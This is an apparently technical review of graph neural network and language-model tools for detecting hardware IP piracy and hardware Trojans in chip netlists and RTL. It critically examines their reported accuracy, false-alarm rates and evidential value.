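A graph-level model can consider the whole design, but the readout may hide a small Trojan. If the readout averages the nodes, 20 malicious gates in a circuit of 10,000 contribute 0.2% of the result. Taking the maximum, as GNN4TJ does, lets a single unusual node stand out. Yu and colleagues' tool also scores the nodes before the readout and keeps only the top-scoring fraction, for example half. Even with these steps, the verdict does not show where in the design the Trojan is.

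A node-level model flags individual gates, but training it requires a label for every gate, and it classifies each gate using only the surrounding circuit that message passing has reached. Because it makes a separate prediction for each gate, it also has many more chances to be wrong. If it wrongly flags one clean gate in a thousand, a clean circuit of 10,000 gates will produce about ten false alarms. A company that rejected any design with a flagged gate would reject nearly every design of that size. Graph-level and node-level accuracy figures are therefore not directly comparable.

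### The same function from different gates

A NAND gate gives the opposite output to an AND gate, and an inverter reverses it again. Together they do exactly what the AND gate does:

| a | b | a AND b | a NAND b | NAND, then inverter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Replacing the first AND gate in the carry circuit with this pair leaves the carry unchanged for every input. The embeddings, however, are now different:

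| Gate | Start | After one round |
|---|---|---|
| NAND | (0, 0, 1, 0) | (0, 0, 0.5, 0.5) |
| Inverter | (0, 0, 0, 1) | (0, 0.33, 0.33, 0.33) |
| Second AND | (1, 0, 0, 0) | (0.5, 0.5, 0, 0) |
| OR | (0, 1, 0, 0) | (0.33, 0.33, 0, 0.33) |

The circuit embedding changes from (0.56, 0.44, 0, 0) to (0.21, 0.29, 0.21, 0.29). The cosine similarity of the two embeddings, which measures how closely they point in the same direction, is 0.68 out of a maximum of 1. Training could reduce the difference by finding weights that treat a NAND and an inverter much like an AND, but the update rule doesn't guarantee that it will.

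Circuits that compute different functions can also get the same embedding. Connecting the first AND gate to a and c, instead of a and b, gives the wrong carry when a and b are 1 and c is 0. Every number in the original three-gate calculation stays the same, though, because the graph has no nodes for the inputs. Adding input nodes would reveal this change, but Alrahis and colleagues note that standard GNNs are mathematically limited in how well they can tell graphs apart, so some different circuits will still get identical embeddings.

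The model therefore learns structure, meaning which gates there are and how they connect. Structure alone doesn't determine who owns a circuit or whether it is malicious. The tree of 63 AND gates could be the trigger of a Trojan or an ordinary circuit that recognises a memory address, and a pirated block can be identical to a licensed one. A detector can only learn which structures tended to carry which labels in its training data, and attackers exploit this by changing the structure while keeping the function they want.

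### Training a model on function

One remedy is to standardise the circuit before the model processes it by converting it to an and-inverter graph (AIG), which represents any logic using only two-input AND gates and inversions marked on the wires. Two inversions in a row cancel out, so the NAND and inverter would turn back into the original AND gate. The conversion does not undo larger rearrangements. *Functional Matching of Logic Subgraphs* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a × (b + c), which equals a × b + a × c, although only the first version contains a circuit that adds b and c.

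Zheng and colleagues tested whether models could detect a smaller circuit's function inside a larger circuit that software had restructured. Methods based on structure were right about half the time, often because they gave the same answer for every pair. A model trained to give equivalent circuits similar embeddings was right 93.8% of the time on average. The circuits were moderate in size and each had one output, so the result may not hold for a complete commercial block.

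Other models learn function from truth tables. According to *MPBMC* (2026), DeepGate learns to predict the share of 1s in a gate's truth table. The AND gate and its NAND-and-inverter replacement both have a 1 in one of four rows, so the correct prediction is the same for both. But it is also the same for a different function, "a and not b". DeepGate2 therefore also learns to predict how many rows differ between two gates, which is two of four for AND and "a and not b". *FuncGNN* (Zhao, 2025) evaluates a newer model on the same two kinds of prediction.

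Training on function does not by itself make embeddings stable. In *CircuitGate*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) used four standard synthesis procedures to restructure 20 circuits without changing their function. They then measured how well each model's embeddings kept their pattern of similarities, on a scale where 1 means no change. A plain graph convolutional network (GCN), the type of GNN in GNN4TJ and GNN4IP, scored between 0.60 and 0.73. DeepGate did worse, at 0.41 to 0.54. CircuitGate, which also uses information about which of the circuit's inputs can affect each gate, did best, at 0.79 to 0.88, but its embeddings still shifted. The experiment did not test piracy or Trojan detection.

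Representing a circuit's function more accurately should help more with detecting piracy than with detecting Trojans. A resynthesized copy keeps the original's function, though an independent design may also have that function. A Trojan triggered by only one combination of 64 inputs changes one row in 2^64 of the truth table, so a model that compares truth tables would rate the infected and clean circuits as practically identical. Detecting that Trojan requires the structural detail that a purely functional embedding is designed to ignore.

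### Hand-chosen features and language models

Before GNNs, engineers chose which features of a circuit to measure. One detector that Yu and colleagues describe calculates 11 features for each net in a netlist and passes them to an ordinary neural network, which labels the net as normal or part of a Trojan. Such features are quick to compute and easier to explain than an embedding, but the classifier cannot use anything the engineers left out.

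Alrahis and colleagues tested how much message passing adds by giving the same gate features to their GNN, GNN-RE, and to a support vector machine, an older method that classified each gate separately. They report an accuracy of 98.87% for the GNN and 81.43% for the support vector machine, even though the features already included some information about nearby gates. The task was to identify sub-circuits, so the gain may be different for Trojans.

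Language models can work from the RTL as text, without a graph. In *TrojanLoC*, Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2025) argue that conversion to a graph discards meaning, because a single RTL statement can expand into thousands of gates, and that GNNs with few rounds miss the wider context. They used language models trained on hardware code to produce an embedding for each fragment of text, averaged these into one embedding per module and trained a separate classifier on the averages. They did the same for individual lines of code to locate the Trojan.

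| Method | Input | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| GNN4TJ | Data-flow graph | 27% |
| TrojanSAINT (node-level GNN) | Netlist | 80% |
| GPT-4o, asked directly | RTL text | 94% |
| TrojanLoC | RTL text | 97–99% |

The comparison favours language models, but probably overstates their advantage. About 80% of the designs contained a Trojan, so labelling every design as infected would have matched TrojanSAINT's score. The two GNN figures also leave out designs that the tools could not process, 14% for GNN4TJ and 21% for TrojanSAINT. More importantly, another language model, GPT-4.1, wrote the Trojans. Xiao and colleagues removed revealing comments and variable names, but their classifiers may still have relied on GPT-4.1's coding style, which a human attacker's Trojan would not share.

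TrojanLoC also needs source code, so it cannot check a block delivered only as a netlist.

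## Checking whether a design was copied

An owner who suspects piracy needs to know how similar its circuit is to the suspected copy. Yasaei, Yu and colleagues (2021) were the first to train a graph neural network to make this comparison, in *GNN4IP*. They assumed that the thief could be a designer, a competitor or a foundry, and might alter the stolen design before selling it as original work.

### Turning two circuits into one score

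GNN4IP converts each circuit into a data-flow graph and processes both graphs with the same network, using the same weights. After two rounds of message passing, the network keeps the half of the nodes that it scores as most relevant and takes the largest value of each feature among them. Each circuit ends up with an embedding of 16 numbers. If h₁ and h₂ are the two embeddings, their cosine similarity is:

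y = (h₁ · h₂) / (|h₁| |h₂|)

The numerator multiplies the numbers in matching positions of the two embeddings and adds the results. Dividing by the product of the embeddings' lengths means that only their directions affect the score, y, which runs from −1 to 1. GNN4IP reports piracy if y exceeds a threshold, δ.

Training uses pairs of circuits that carry the label "similar" or "different", and adjusts the weights to reduce a penalty called the loss:

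- for a similar pair, loss = 1 − y
- for a different pair, loss = max(0, y − 0.5)

As a simplified example in two dimensions, suppose the owner's circuit has the embedding (3, 4) and a suspect circuit has the embedding (4, 3). Both have length 5, so their cosine similarity is (3 × 4 + 4 × 3) / (5 × 5), or 0.96.

| Suspect's embedding | Similarity to (3, 4) | Loss if the label is "similar" | Loss if the label is "different" |
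|---|---|---|---|
| (4, 3) | 0.96 | 0.04 | 0.46 |
| (5, 0) | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| (4, −3) | 0 | 1 | 0 |

A similar pair incurs some loss until its embeddings point in exactly the same direction, but a different pair incurs none once its score falls to 0.5. Training therefore does not push the scores of different pairs below 0.5, and a score of 0.96 does not mean a 96% chance of copying. The verdict also depends on the threshold δ. Setting δ to 0.5 would flag the suspect at (5, 0), but setting it to 0.9 would not. Yasaei and colleagues chose the value that gave the highest accuracy on their data, but a user can change it.

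### What the accuracy figures measure

*GNN4IP* reports an accuracy of 96% in its abstract, but its results give 97.21% for RTL and 94.61% for netlists. The 96% is probably the unweighted average of the two, which is 95.9%. Weighting by the number of pairs would give 96.9%. The relevant figure for an assessor with a netlist is 94.61%.

The full collection covers 50 designs in 390 RTL files and 143 netlists, which Yasaei and colleagues combined into 19,094 similar pairs and 66,631 different ones. A program that always answered "different" would be right 78% of the time. They trained the model on 80% of the pairs and tested it on the rest. Because they split the pairs rather than the circuits, nearly every circuit in the test had already appeared in training, paired with another circuit.

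All 143 netlists are versions of six circuits from ISCAS-85, a set of small benchmarks published in 1985, so they are much less varied than a reader would expect from the total of 50 designs. Most are obfuscated, meaning that their structure differs from the original's but their function is the same. The average similarity between versions of the same circuit was above 0.99 for all six, and the average between different circuits was −0.16. Yasaei and colleagues conclude that GNN4IP finds the original in an obfuscated copy 100% of the time. That is a good result for these obfuscation methods, but it is little evidence that GNN4IP would catch a thief who chooses changes to evade it.

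The model missed no copies among the netlists, so all its errors there were false alarms, though some of those may not have been mistakes. Two of the six circuits, c499 and c1355, both correct single-bit errors in 32-bit data, and c1355 is c499 with each XOR gate built from four NANDs. The owner of c499 would want c1355 flagged. But Yu and colleagues, who used the same collection, listed the two as different designs and labelled designs from different categories as dissimilar. If *GNN4IP* did the same, a match between c499 and c1355 counted as an error. Such pairs make up about 4.3% of all netlist pairs, and the total error rate was 5.39%, so they could account for most of the false alarms. The published totals don't separate the errors by circuit, so we can't tell whether they do.

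Other researchers have used even narrower data. According to *PoisonedGNN* (2023), a paper on tampering with such detectors, the dataset released with GNN4IP has 74 netlists from only three ISCAS-85 circuits: 23 versions of c432, 22 of c499 and 29 of c880. They form 2,701 pairs, of which 890 are similar and 1,811 different. A GNN4IP model trained on 80% of these pairs classified the rest with 100% accuracy, but it only had to tell three circuits apart, each with fewer than 400 gates. *GRAFT* (2026) used the same 74 netlists five years after GNN4IP appeared.

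Yu and colleagues reran the method with their own tool and got accuracies of 94.38% on RTL and 98.82% on netlists, whereas the original results were more accurate on RTL. The method and the collection were nominally the same, so a difference of three or four points between two piracy detectors on this data is weak evidence that one is better.

### Finding one stolen block in a larger design

A thief may take a single block and build it into a larger product. Yasaei and colleagues tested GNN4IP on this case by comparing designs with their own parts, such as a processor with its arithmetic logic unit (ALU), the block that does its calculations. The average score across 50 such comparisons was 0.53, between the averages for unrelated designs (−0.08) and for different code for the same design (0.96).

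The partial match therefore shows in the score, but the score is almost exactly at the point where the training loss stops separating pairs of different designs. A threshold of 0.6 would miss most copied ALUs of this kind. Lowering it to 0.4 would catch them but cause more false alarms. A block that makes up a small fraction of a large chip would probably be harder to detect, because the readout describes the whole chip in 16 numbers.

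Dividing the suspect design's netlist into blocks would help, but synthesis often removes the boundaries between them. Older methods cut out candidate blocks and checked each one against a library of known components, which was slow and could not recognise variants missing from the library. *GNN-RE* (Alrahis, Sengupta and colleagues, 2021) recovers the boundaries by labelling each gate with the type of sub-circuit it belongs to. It labelled 98.82% of gates correctly on average, on the team's own circuits and three public benchmark sets.

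The owner of a design could use these labels to find every multiplier in a suspect chip and compare each one with the multipliers in that design. The labels show only what a block does, so finding a multiplier is not by itself evidence of theft.

The same labels are useful to a copier who has recovered a rival's netlist and wants to know which gates form the valuable part. Alrahis and colleagues found that traditional logic locking had no meaningful effect on the model's accuracy, so a lock that stops the chip from working may not hide what its parts do. At 98.82% accuracy, however, a netlist of 10,000 gates would have about 118 wrong labels. An owner looking for a region to examine can tolerate these errors, but a copier has to correct the block's boundary before the extracted block will work.

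### Later similarity tools

Newer systems still turn each circuit into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and compare the lists. *HWSim* (Jiang, Ji and colleagues, 2024) compares netlists as directed graphs. It trains its network by metric learning, which adjusts the embeddings so that the distance between them reflects how similar the circuits are. GNN4IP's loss works on the same principle.

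*CircuitHD* replaces the graph neural network with hyperdimensional computing, which encodes a circuit as a very long vector and needs little training. It recognised circuits with 97% accuracy and can also be applied to piracy detection. It uses the ISCAS-85 and ITC-99 benchmarks, which are old circuits that also appear in other work covered here.

A shortage of realistic netlists limits all of these tools, since companies rarely publish their designs. *Wrong Code, Right Structure* addresses this shortage by having language models write RTL and then synthesizing it into netlists. Much of the code has functional errors, but the paper reports that models trained on these netlists matched or beat those trained on scarce high-quality data. It names piracy detection as one use for the embeddings.

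### Copied RTL and code written by language models

Language models have also created a new way to copy a design, because a model trained on a company's RTL may reproduce part of it for a user who has never seen the original. *VeriLeaky* (2025) addresses the conflict between protecting such code and using it to improve a model.

*CircuitGuard* (2025) measures this kind of leakage by comparing generated RTL with reference designs. It combines an embedding of the code's text with structural features, such as the module hierarchy and recurring patterns like multiplexers, decoders and shifters. It then calculates cosine similarity, as GNN4IP does, and can return the closest matches from a large collection.

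*Large Language Model for Verilog Code Generation* (2025), a review of the field, finds that existing infringement checks rely heavily on surface similarity in the text and often miss copies that do the same thing in different code. For example, a full adder written as `a + b + c` shares little text with one that spells out each gate. The review also warns that checks can wrongly flag the reuse of a standard interface as theft. It calls for benchmarks that test functional similarity and track where code came from.

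Comparing several descriptions of each design can reduce both errors. *REFORGE* (2026), a tool for repairing bugs in RTL, does this to avoid offering its user several versions of the same repair. It gives the netlist and the signal activity a weight of 0.3 each, the syntax tree 0.2, and the text and the hardware cost 0.1 each. Two repairs with no text or syntax in common would still score 0.7 out of 1 if everything else matched. *REFORGE* uses the score only to sort candidates, and checks groups with identical hardware costs for exact equivalence. Nobody has shown that these weights suit piracy detection, but an owner could reasonably work in the same order, using a quick score to choose which pairs to put through a slower comparison.

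### Comparing one design with ten thousand

Suppose a marketplace for hardware IP wants to check each new netlist against the 10,000 in its catalogue. GNN4IP took 5.9 milliseconds to compare a pair of netlists, so each search would take about a minute. Preparing the catalogue would take longer, because Yu and colleagues needed 245 seconds on average to build a data-flow graph. At that rate, one machine would need 28 days to build 10,000 graphs, although it would have to build each graph only once.

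False alarms are a bigger problem. About 84% of the netlist pairs in *GNN4IP* were of different circuits, and all the errors were on those pairs, so the overall error rate of 5.39% corresponds to a false alarm rate of about 6.4%. If every match between c499 and c1355 was correct, the false alarm rate for the remaining pairs was about 1.4%.

| False alarm rate | Expected false accusations among 10,000 unrelated designs |
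|---|---|
| 6.4% | 640 |
| 1.4% | 140 |
| 0.1% | 10 |
| 0.01% | 1 |

If the catalogue also contained one original and the detector found it, then at the highest rate a reviewer would have to pick it out of about 641 matches. A higher threshold would shorten the list but might exclude the original.

The same score is much stronger evidence against a single company that the owner already has reason to suspect. If other evidence puts the probability of copying at 50% before the comparison, and the detector flags every copy and 6.4% of unrelated designs, a match raises that probability to about 94%. In the marketplace search, the probability that a matched design was copied is about 0.2%. An expert who reports a match should therefore say how many other designs the owner searched before finding it.

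The 100% accuracy on the released data doesn't rule out false alarms, because it rests on only about 360 different pairs. By a standard statistical rule, no false alarms in 360 independent trials is still compatible with a rate of 0.8%, which would mean 80 false accusations in the marketplace search. The pairs also aren't independent, since they all come from three circuits. Showing that the rate is below 1 in 10,000 would take about 30,000 independent comparisons without a false alarm.

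Yasaei and colleagues make a more favourable comparison with watermarking. They compare GNN4IP's rate of missed copies, which was zero for netlists, with a watermark's "probability of coincidence", which was 1.11 × 10⁻⁸⁷ for the best earlier method. But that probability is the chance that another designer would independently produce the same watermark and be falsely accused of copying, so it should be compared with GNN4IP's false alarm rate. On that measure the watermark does far better, provided it survives in the copy.

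### What a match is evidence of

In GNN4IP's training data, a pair of files is labelled "piracy" if both implement the same kind of design, whether or not one was copied from the other. Yu and colleagues explain that some of the RTL came from in-house designers who had all received the same specification, so two of them could write a processor independently and the pair would still be labelled "piracy". The model learns to recognise the same design in different forms, which helps find suspected copies, but its training gives it no way to tell a copy from an independent design.

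Two designs can share an origin without any wrongdoing, since both companies may have a right to use the block. The owner therefore has to show that the other company had access to the design and had no right to use it in this way.

Yasaei and colleagues list three ways a thief could get the original design, and these suggest where to look for evidence of access. A customer may have bought the block for limited use, which should leave a licence and a delivery record. A dishonest employee may have leaked it, as in the Micron case. Or the thief may have reverse-engineered a chip, which leaves the owner with fewer records and may be lawful.

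Access to the original design is harder to trace if a language model wrote the suspect code. The user may never have seen the original, so the evidence would be in the model's training data, which the user usually can't inspect.

In a patent case, the court instead compares the accused chip with the wording of the patent's claims, and the patent's owner may never have built a circuit that GNN4IP could use as a reference. In *the challenge of proof in a semiconductor patent case*, the law firm Robins Kaplan advises that no single type of proof necessarily outweighs all the others. It notes that companies generate an enormous amount of data while designing a chip. Dated design files could support a claim of independent work by showing a circuit developing step by step. A circuit that suddenly appeared in finished form would need an explanation.

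### Evidence from the finished chip

If the accused company won't hand over its design files, the design's owner can buy the chip and have a laboratory take it apart. Von Rekowski describes how researchers at Fraunhofer EMFT, a Munich institute that offers this service, remove the layers with plasma etching, grinding and polishing. The hard part is exposing each metal layer evenly across the whole area. The researchers then convert images of the layers into a GDSII layout file and analyse the materials, the dimensions of the structures and the electrical connections. Kovac and Zweifel, of the same institute, describe comparing the extracted layout with the original design, and report results from chips made with processes as fine as 7 nm.

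Lippmann, Baehr and colleagues (2025) report on RESEC, a project to develop and verify a complete reverse-engineering process for chips at 40 nm and below, including sample preparation, image analysis and netlist analysis. A learned similarity detector would fit at the end of such a process, so its input would contain any mistakes in the recovered netlist.

A matching layout is stronger evidence of copying than a similar netlist. Placement software can arrange the same gates in a huge number of ways, so two independent teams are very unlikely to put thousands of them in the same positions. An investigator can also show a judge images of both layouts and point to the features they share, which is easier to challenge and defend than an embedding. A shared mistake, or a shared group of gates that does nothing, is particularly hard to explain as coincidence. Fraunhofer still describes its analyses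 as helping to identify "potential" infringement.

Failing to find a layout match proves much less than finding one, because resynthesizing stolen RTL produces a new layout even when the code was copied line for line. The owner then has to rely on the recovered netlist, where a learned detector can help an expert find the blocks most worth comparing by hand.

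## Checking a design for hidden Trojans

Unlike an owner checking for piracy, a buyer checking a block for Trojans usually has nothing to compare it with, so a detector has to judge the block by what it learned from other circuits. Since 2021, developers have moved from classifying whole designs to flagging individual gates and lines of code, and the detection rates they report for netlists have risen from 84% to more than 99%. False alarms affect how much work a detector saves an engineer at least as much as the detection rate does.

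### One verdict for the whole design

The group behind GNN4IP published GNN4TJ in 2021. It uses a data-flow graph of the RTL to label a whole design infected or clean. According to *Graph Neural Networks for Hardware Vulnerability Analysis* (Alrahis and Sinanoglu, 2023), GNN4TJ's dataset contains Trojans from Trust-Hub in three base circuits (an AES encryption core, a PIC processor and an RS232 serial port), plus clean designs of other kinds. To test the model on one base circuit, the developers left that circuit out of training.

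They reported a recall of 97%. Recall, also called the true-positive rate, is the share of infected designs that the detector finds. Unlike accuracy, it doesn't count mistakes on clean designs. Alrahis and Sinanoglu reran GNN4TJ and measured an accuracy of 80% on both AES and PIC and 87.5% on RS232. The test sets may have been very small, since four correct answers out of five would give 80% and seven out of eight would give 87.5%. GNN4TJ did far worse in the TrojanLoC comparison described earlier.

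A year later, Yasaei, Chen and colleagues (2022) reported the same recall for RTL in *Hardware Trojan Detection using Graph Neural Networks* and added a second model for netlists. They started from 34 kinds of Trust-Hub Trojan, put some of them into two more encryption circuits, DES and RC5, and added more clean designs. They synthesized each of the resulting 85 infected and 47 clean designs into a matching netlist. They again withheld every version of one base circuit at a time for testing.

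The netlists were much harder to handle. An AES design had about 13,000 nodes as an RTL graph but about 300,000 as a netlist graph, which caused memory shortages. The team cut the netlist graph to about 100,000 nodes by removing those that only recorded how wires were bundled or split. They also reduced the number of node labels from 300 to 17. Some of the RTL labels came from signal names such as `clk`, which synthesis replaces with arbitrary names.

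| | RTL model | Netlist model |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 97% | 84% |
| Precision | 92% | 91% |
| F1 score | 94% | 86% |
| Time per design | 0.02 seconds | 13.7 seconds |

Precision is the share of flagged designs that are infected. The F1 score combines precision (P) and recall (R) as 2PR / (P + R), so it is high only when both are high. These scores are less impressive than they look because 64% of the designs in the collection were infected. A program that called every design infected would have 100% recall, 64% precision and an F1 score of 78%, only eight points below the netlist model's.

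The models did better on the three encryption circuits than on the processor and the serial port. Yasaei and colleagues attribute this to the fact that a model tested on one encryption circuit had trained on the other two. A buyer can therefore expect weaker results on types of circuit that the training data barely covers.

Their netlists are also less thoroughly optimised than the commercial ones an integrator would normally receive. Synthesis deletes logic that affects no output, which would have removed the Trojans that only waste power. Yasaei and colleagues therefore set the synthesis tool to keep every signal and cell the designer had defined.

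### From a verdict to a location

An engineer who learns only that a 100,000-gate block is infected still has to find the Trojan. *Golden Reference-Free Hardware Trojan Localization using Graph Convolutional Network* (Yasaei, Faezi and Al Faruque, 2022) took the first step towards locating it. The method classifies each node of an RTL data-flow graph and maps the suspicious nodes back to signals and operations in the code. The paper reports an accuracy of 99.6% and an F1 score of 93.1% on circuits absent from training. Every design in the dataset was infected, so the results do not show how often the model would flag something in a clean one.

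*TrojanSAINT* (Lashen, Alrahis and colleagues, 2023) did the same for netlists. Its model classifies each gate as Trojan or benign, using the gate's type, number of connections and distance from the circuit's inputs and outputs. Large netlists are hard to train on whole, so the model trains on smaller pieces of the graph, sampled by random walks.

Trojan gates made up only 1.94% of the average netlist in Lashen and colleagues' collection, and a model trained on so few examples rarely assigns a gate a high probability of being malicious. With the usual cut-off of 0.5, the older GNN-RE model found 7% of Trojan gates and logistic regression, a simple statistical classifier, found none. The researchers therefore lowered the cut-off. They chose the value that, on a separate validation set of circuits, gave the highest average of the true-positive rate and the true-negative rate, which is the share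 of clean gates that the model classifies as clean.

Lashen and colleagues give two sets of results on the 17 Trust-Hub netlists in their abstract. People often quote the better set, a true-positive rate of 98% and a true-negative rate of 96%. The paper calls this the "best case" because the validation set was also the test set. They chose the cut-off using the correct answers for the circuit they were testing, which no buyer has. When they kept the test circuit out of both training and the choice of cut-off, which they call practical validation, the true-positive rate fell to 78% and the true-negative rate to 85%.

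Results varied widely around those averages. The model found every Trojan gate in two versions of the s35932 benchmark, with almost no false alarms. It found 13% of the Trojan gates in one version of s38584, and it wrongly flagged half the clean gates in one RS232 design. The graph neural network did only modestly better than XGBoost, which combines many decision trees and does no message passing. With the same features and the same way of choosing a cut-off, XGBoost reached 80% and 76%.

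### Detectors from 2025 and 2026

Thorat, Hasan and colleagues (2025) returned to RTL and to one verdict per design in *TROJAN-GUARD*. They aimed to cover a wider range of circuits, including RISC-V processors, and compared three kinds of graph neural network with two, three and five rounds of message passing. The simplest, a graph convolutional network with two rounds, did best, with a precision of 98.66% and a recall of 92.30%. With five rounds, the same network had an accuracy of 69.4%, lower than the 78% it would have reached by calling every design infected.

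The collection had 51 designs, 40 infected and 11 clean, and each test set had about two clean designs. A single false alarm would therefore misclassify about half the clean designs in a test, so the precision figure provides little evidence of how the detector would perform on a large number of clean blocks. The paper's claim to handle large designs also warrants caution, because the two RISC-V graphs whose sizes it lists have fewer than 1,600 nodes each, whereas its AES graphs have more than 20,000.

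Thorat and colleagues also shrank the model's weights to an eighth of their size by storing each in 4 bits instead of 32. Precision fell from 98.66% to 92.2%. For most integrators, the smaller size isn't worth the lost precision, because they check a block once and can afford a larger graphics card.

TrojanLoC, from December 2025, used far more data. Xiao and colleagues started with about 4,000 clean designs and had GPT-4.1 write four infected versions of each, one for each kind of effect in Trust-Hub's taxonomy. The result was more than 17,000 designs. TrojanLoC detected nearly all the infected modules and identified the type of Trojan correctly up to 84% of the time.

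TrojanLoC can also score each line of code. A Trojan line often looks innocent on its own, because an assignment that leaks a key resembles any other assignment. Scoring each line together with its neighbours raised the F1 score for Trojan lines from 0.81 to about 0.88. Xiao and colleagues report that the real Trojan lines consistently ranked among the most suspicious 3–5%. The average test module had about 113 lines, so an engineer would start by checking four to six, which is manageable, at least for small modules with Trojans like those GPT-4.1 generated.

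*An Enhanced Adaptive Graph Neural Network (AGNN) for Hardware Trojan Identification* (Bhunia, Kule and Rahaman, November 2026) reports the highest figures for netlists, with a true-positive rate of 99.59% and a true-negative rate of 99.98% on 21 Trust-Hub circuits. Its counts add up to two missed gates and two false alarms among roughly 76,000 gates. The network learns how much weight to give each neighbouring gate, and one of its input features is how often a gate's output changes in simulation.

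There are two reasons to doubt that a buyer would get similar results. First, some of the rates listed for individual circuits do not match the counts beside them. By the counts, the model found all nine Trojan gates in one circuit, but the listed rate is 78%. The averages in the abstract match the counts, whereas averaging the listed rates would give about 98.2% and 99.4%. More seriously, Bhunia and colleagues set aside only 15% of their data for testing, yet the counts cover every gate in all 21 circuits. Unless they rotated the test set, the results include gates or circuits that the model had trained on.

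### Asking a language model

A buyer with source code can also ask a general-purpose language model to look for a Trojan. *TrojanWhisper* (Badawy, 2024) reports that GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro identified every infected design with no false alarms. They found 82–98% of the trigger's lines but only 32–46% of the payload's. After changes to the code, Gemini still made no detection errors, while GPT-4o's recall fell to 85.7%. That figure matches six out of seven, so the test was probably small. Both models are well behind those available now.

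VeriChat, an assistant from the University of Florida, combines a language model with conventional verification tools. Antipov (2026) reports in a July news article, *Аппаратные бэкдоры — ВСЁ* ("Hardware backdoors are finished"), that it searches 28,221 research papers before answering and is meant to indicate when it cannot find support for a conclusion. Its answers were 87.73% accurate, and it rejected 92% of questions about made-up technologies devised by its developers.

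*VeriChat* (2026) demonstrates its tool on a third-party AES component in which the developers had planted a Trojan. When three particular bytes arrive in a row, the Trojan leaks the secret key through a status light, one bit at a time. The developers posed as a user who knew nothing about the component and asked what security threats to worry about. According to Antipov, the tool found the extra memory elements, reproduced the leak and proved that the circuit could reveal confidential data.

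VeriChat provides proof in the form of a reproduced leak that an engineer can check, while the classifiers give only a score, such as 0.97, that still needs investigation. However, this test covered only one Trojan, and the people who planted it also ran the search. The trigger was also fairly easy to hit. It was a three-byte sequence with about 16.8 million possible values, so random inputs would hit it in a fraction of a second at the billion tests a second assumed earlier.

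### How many flagged gates are malicious

Detection rates can mislead when Trojan gates are rare. Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Protocol effects on feature-based hardware-Trojan detection across Trust-Hub families*, count 49,124 gates in 16 Trust-Hub netlists, of which 340, or 0.69%, belong to Trojans. Suppose a detector with TrojanSAINT's best-case rates checks all of them:

- Trojan gates found: 98% of 340, or about 333
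- clean gates wrongly flagged: 4% of 48,784, or about 1,951
- share of flagged gates that are malicious: 333 / (333 + 1,951), or about 15%

The detector misses only seven Trojan gates, but more than five out of six of its alarms are false. Its accuracy would be 96%, while a program that labelled every gate Trojan-free would score 99.3%, so accuracy is a nearly useless measure for this task.

The same calculation works for other detectors, such as SALTY, a graph neural network. *Explainability Methods for Hardware Trojan Detection* (Whitten, Wolff and Papachristou, 2026) cites a true-positive rate of 98.47% and a true-negative rate of 98.14% for SALTY. Most published rates are averages over circuits of different sizes, so the calculated results are illustrations rather than predictions.

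| Detector | True-positive / true-negative rate | Trojan gates found | False alarms | Share of flagged gates that are malicious |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TrojanSAINT, practical validation | 78% / 85% | 265 | 7,318 | 3.5% |
| TrojanSAINT, best case | 98% / 96% | 333 | 1,951 | 15% |
| SALTY | 98.47% / 98.14% | 335 | 907 | 27% |
| Adaptive GNN | 99.59% / 99.98% | 339 | 10 | 97% |

For the adaptive GNN, using the averages of the listed rates (98.2% and 99.4%) would lower the last figure from 97% to a little over 50%, almost entirely because the true-negative rate differs by about half a percentage point.

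The share of flags that are correct also depends on what share of the circuit's gates belong to Trojans. In the seven small RS232 netlists, that share is 5.91%, so if a detector flagged 98% of Trojan gates and passed 96% of normal ones, 61% of its flags would be correct. In the three s35932 netlists, only 0.38% of gates belong to Trojans, and about 9% of flags would be correct. For a commercial block, the figure would probably be lower still. If 20 Trojan gates were hidden among a million, the detector would raise about 40,000 false alarms, and roughly one flag in 2,000 would be correct.

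If an engineer took five minutes to check each flagged gate, the roughly 2,285 flags in the best case would take nearly five working weeks, and the 7,583 flags in the practical case almost 16. Such a detector still narrows the search, since the engineer checks only about 5% of the gates in the best case and about 15% in the practical one.

The real workload may be lighter, because a Trojan's gates are connected to one another. An engineer can review neighbouring flagged gates together and leave isolated ones until last. This helps only if the false alarms are scattered, and a legitimate but unusual circuit, such as an error handler, could produce a cluster of them.

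A buyer can also change the cut-off. Lashen and colleagues chose theirs to maximise the average of the true-positive and true-negative rates, which weights the two equally. In this example, one percentage point of the true-positive rate represents about three Trojan gates, while one point of the true-negative rate represents 488 false alarms. An engineer can recognise a Trojan without finding all its gates, so a stricter cut-off that misses more of them but raises far fewer false alarms would often be more useful.

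The same problem affects verdicts on whole designs. If the test designs had the same mix of clean and infected designs as the full collection of Yasaei, Chen and colleagues, the reported precision and recall imply that both models wrongly flagged about 15% of clean designs. If one purchased block in a thousand were infected, a buyer who checked a thousand would get about 150 false alarms, and each flagged block would have about a 0.6% chance of being infected. Nobody knows the true infection rate, but it may be much lower than one in a thousand, since no case has been confirmed.

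### Giving the engineer a reason

Whitten and colleagues measured the review burden directly, on 11,392 gates held out from training. An XGBoost model found 50 of the 72 Trojan gates and raised 54 false alarms, or 4.74 per thousand gates, so nearly half of its flags were correct. A random forest, another method based on decision trees, raised half as many false alarms but found only 38 Trojan gates. An earlier detector that they reexamined found 82.6% of Trojan gates, but about 95% of the gates it flagged were false alarms.

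Even when half the flags are correct, the engineer has to decide which ones to believe, and a score alone doesn't help. Whitten and colleagues compared several ways to explain a flag. One describes the gate in terms a circuit designer would use, for example that many signals converge just upstream of it and that it sits close to a register, as a trigger often does. Another compares the gate with the most similar ones in the training data, and might report that four of the closest five were Trojans.

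The general-purpose tools LIME and SHAP instead estimate how much each feature contributed to the score. They agreed only moderately on which features mattered for a given gate (average rank correlation 0.30, where 1 is full agreement), so an engineer could get different reasons for the same alarm depending on the tool. The descriptions in circuit terms are easier to check against the netlist, though a plausible description of a false alarm could waste an engineer's time.

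### Hand-written rules against learned models

In 2025 the International Conference on Computer-Aided Design (ICCAD) ran a contest on this problem with Cadence Design Systems, a large supplier of chip-design software. The organisers chose ten types of RTL Trojan, eight from Trust-Hub and two from industrial designs, and synthesized them into netlists. They gave out 30 labelled netlists, of which 20 were infected (two for each type) and ten were clean. They kept 60 others for the final test, 40 infected and 20 clean.

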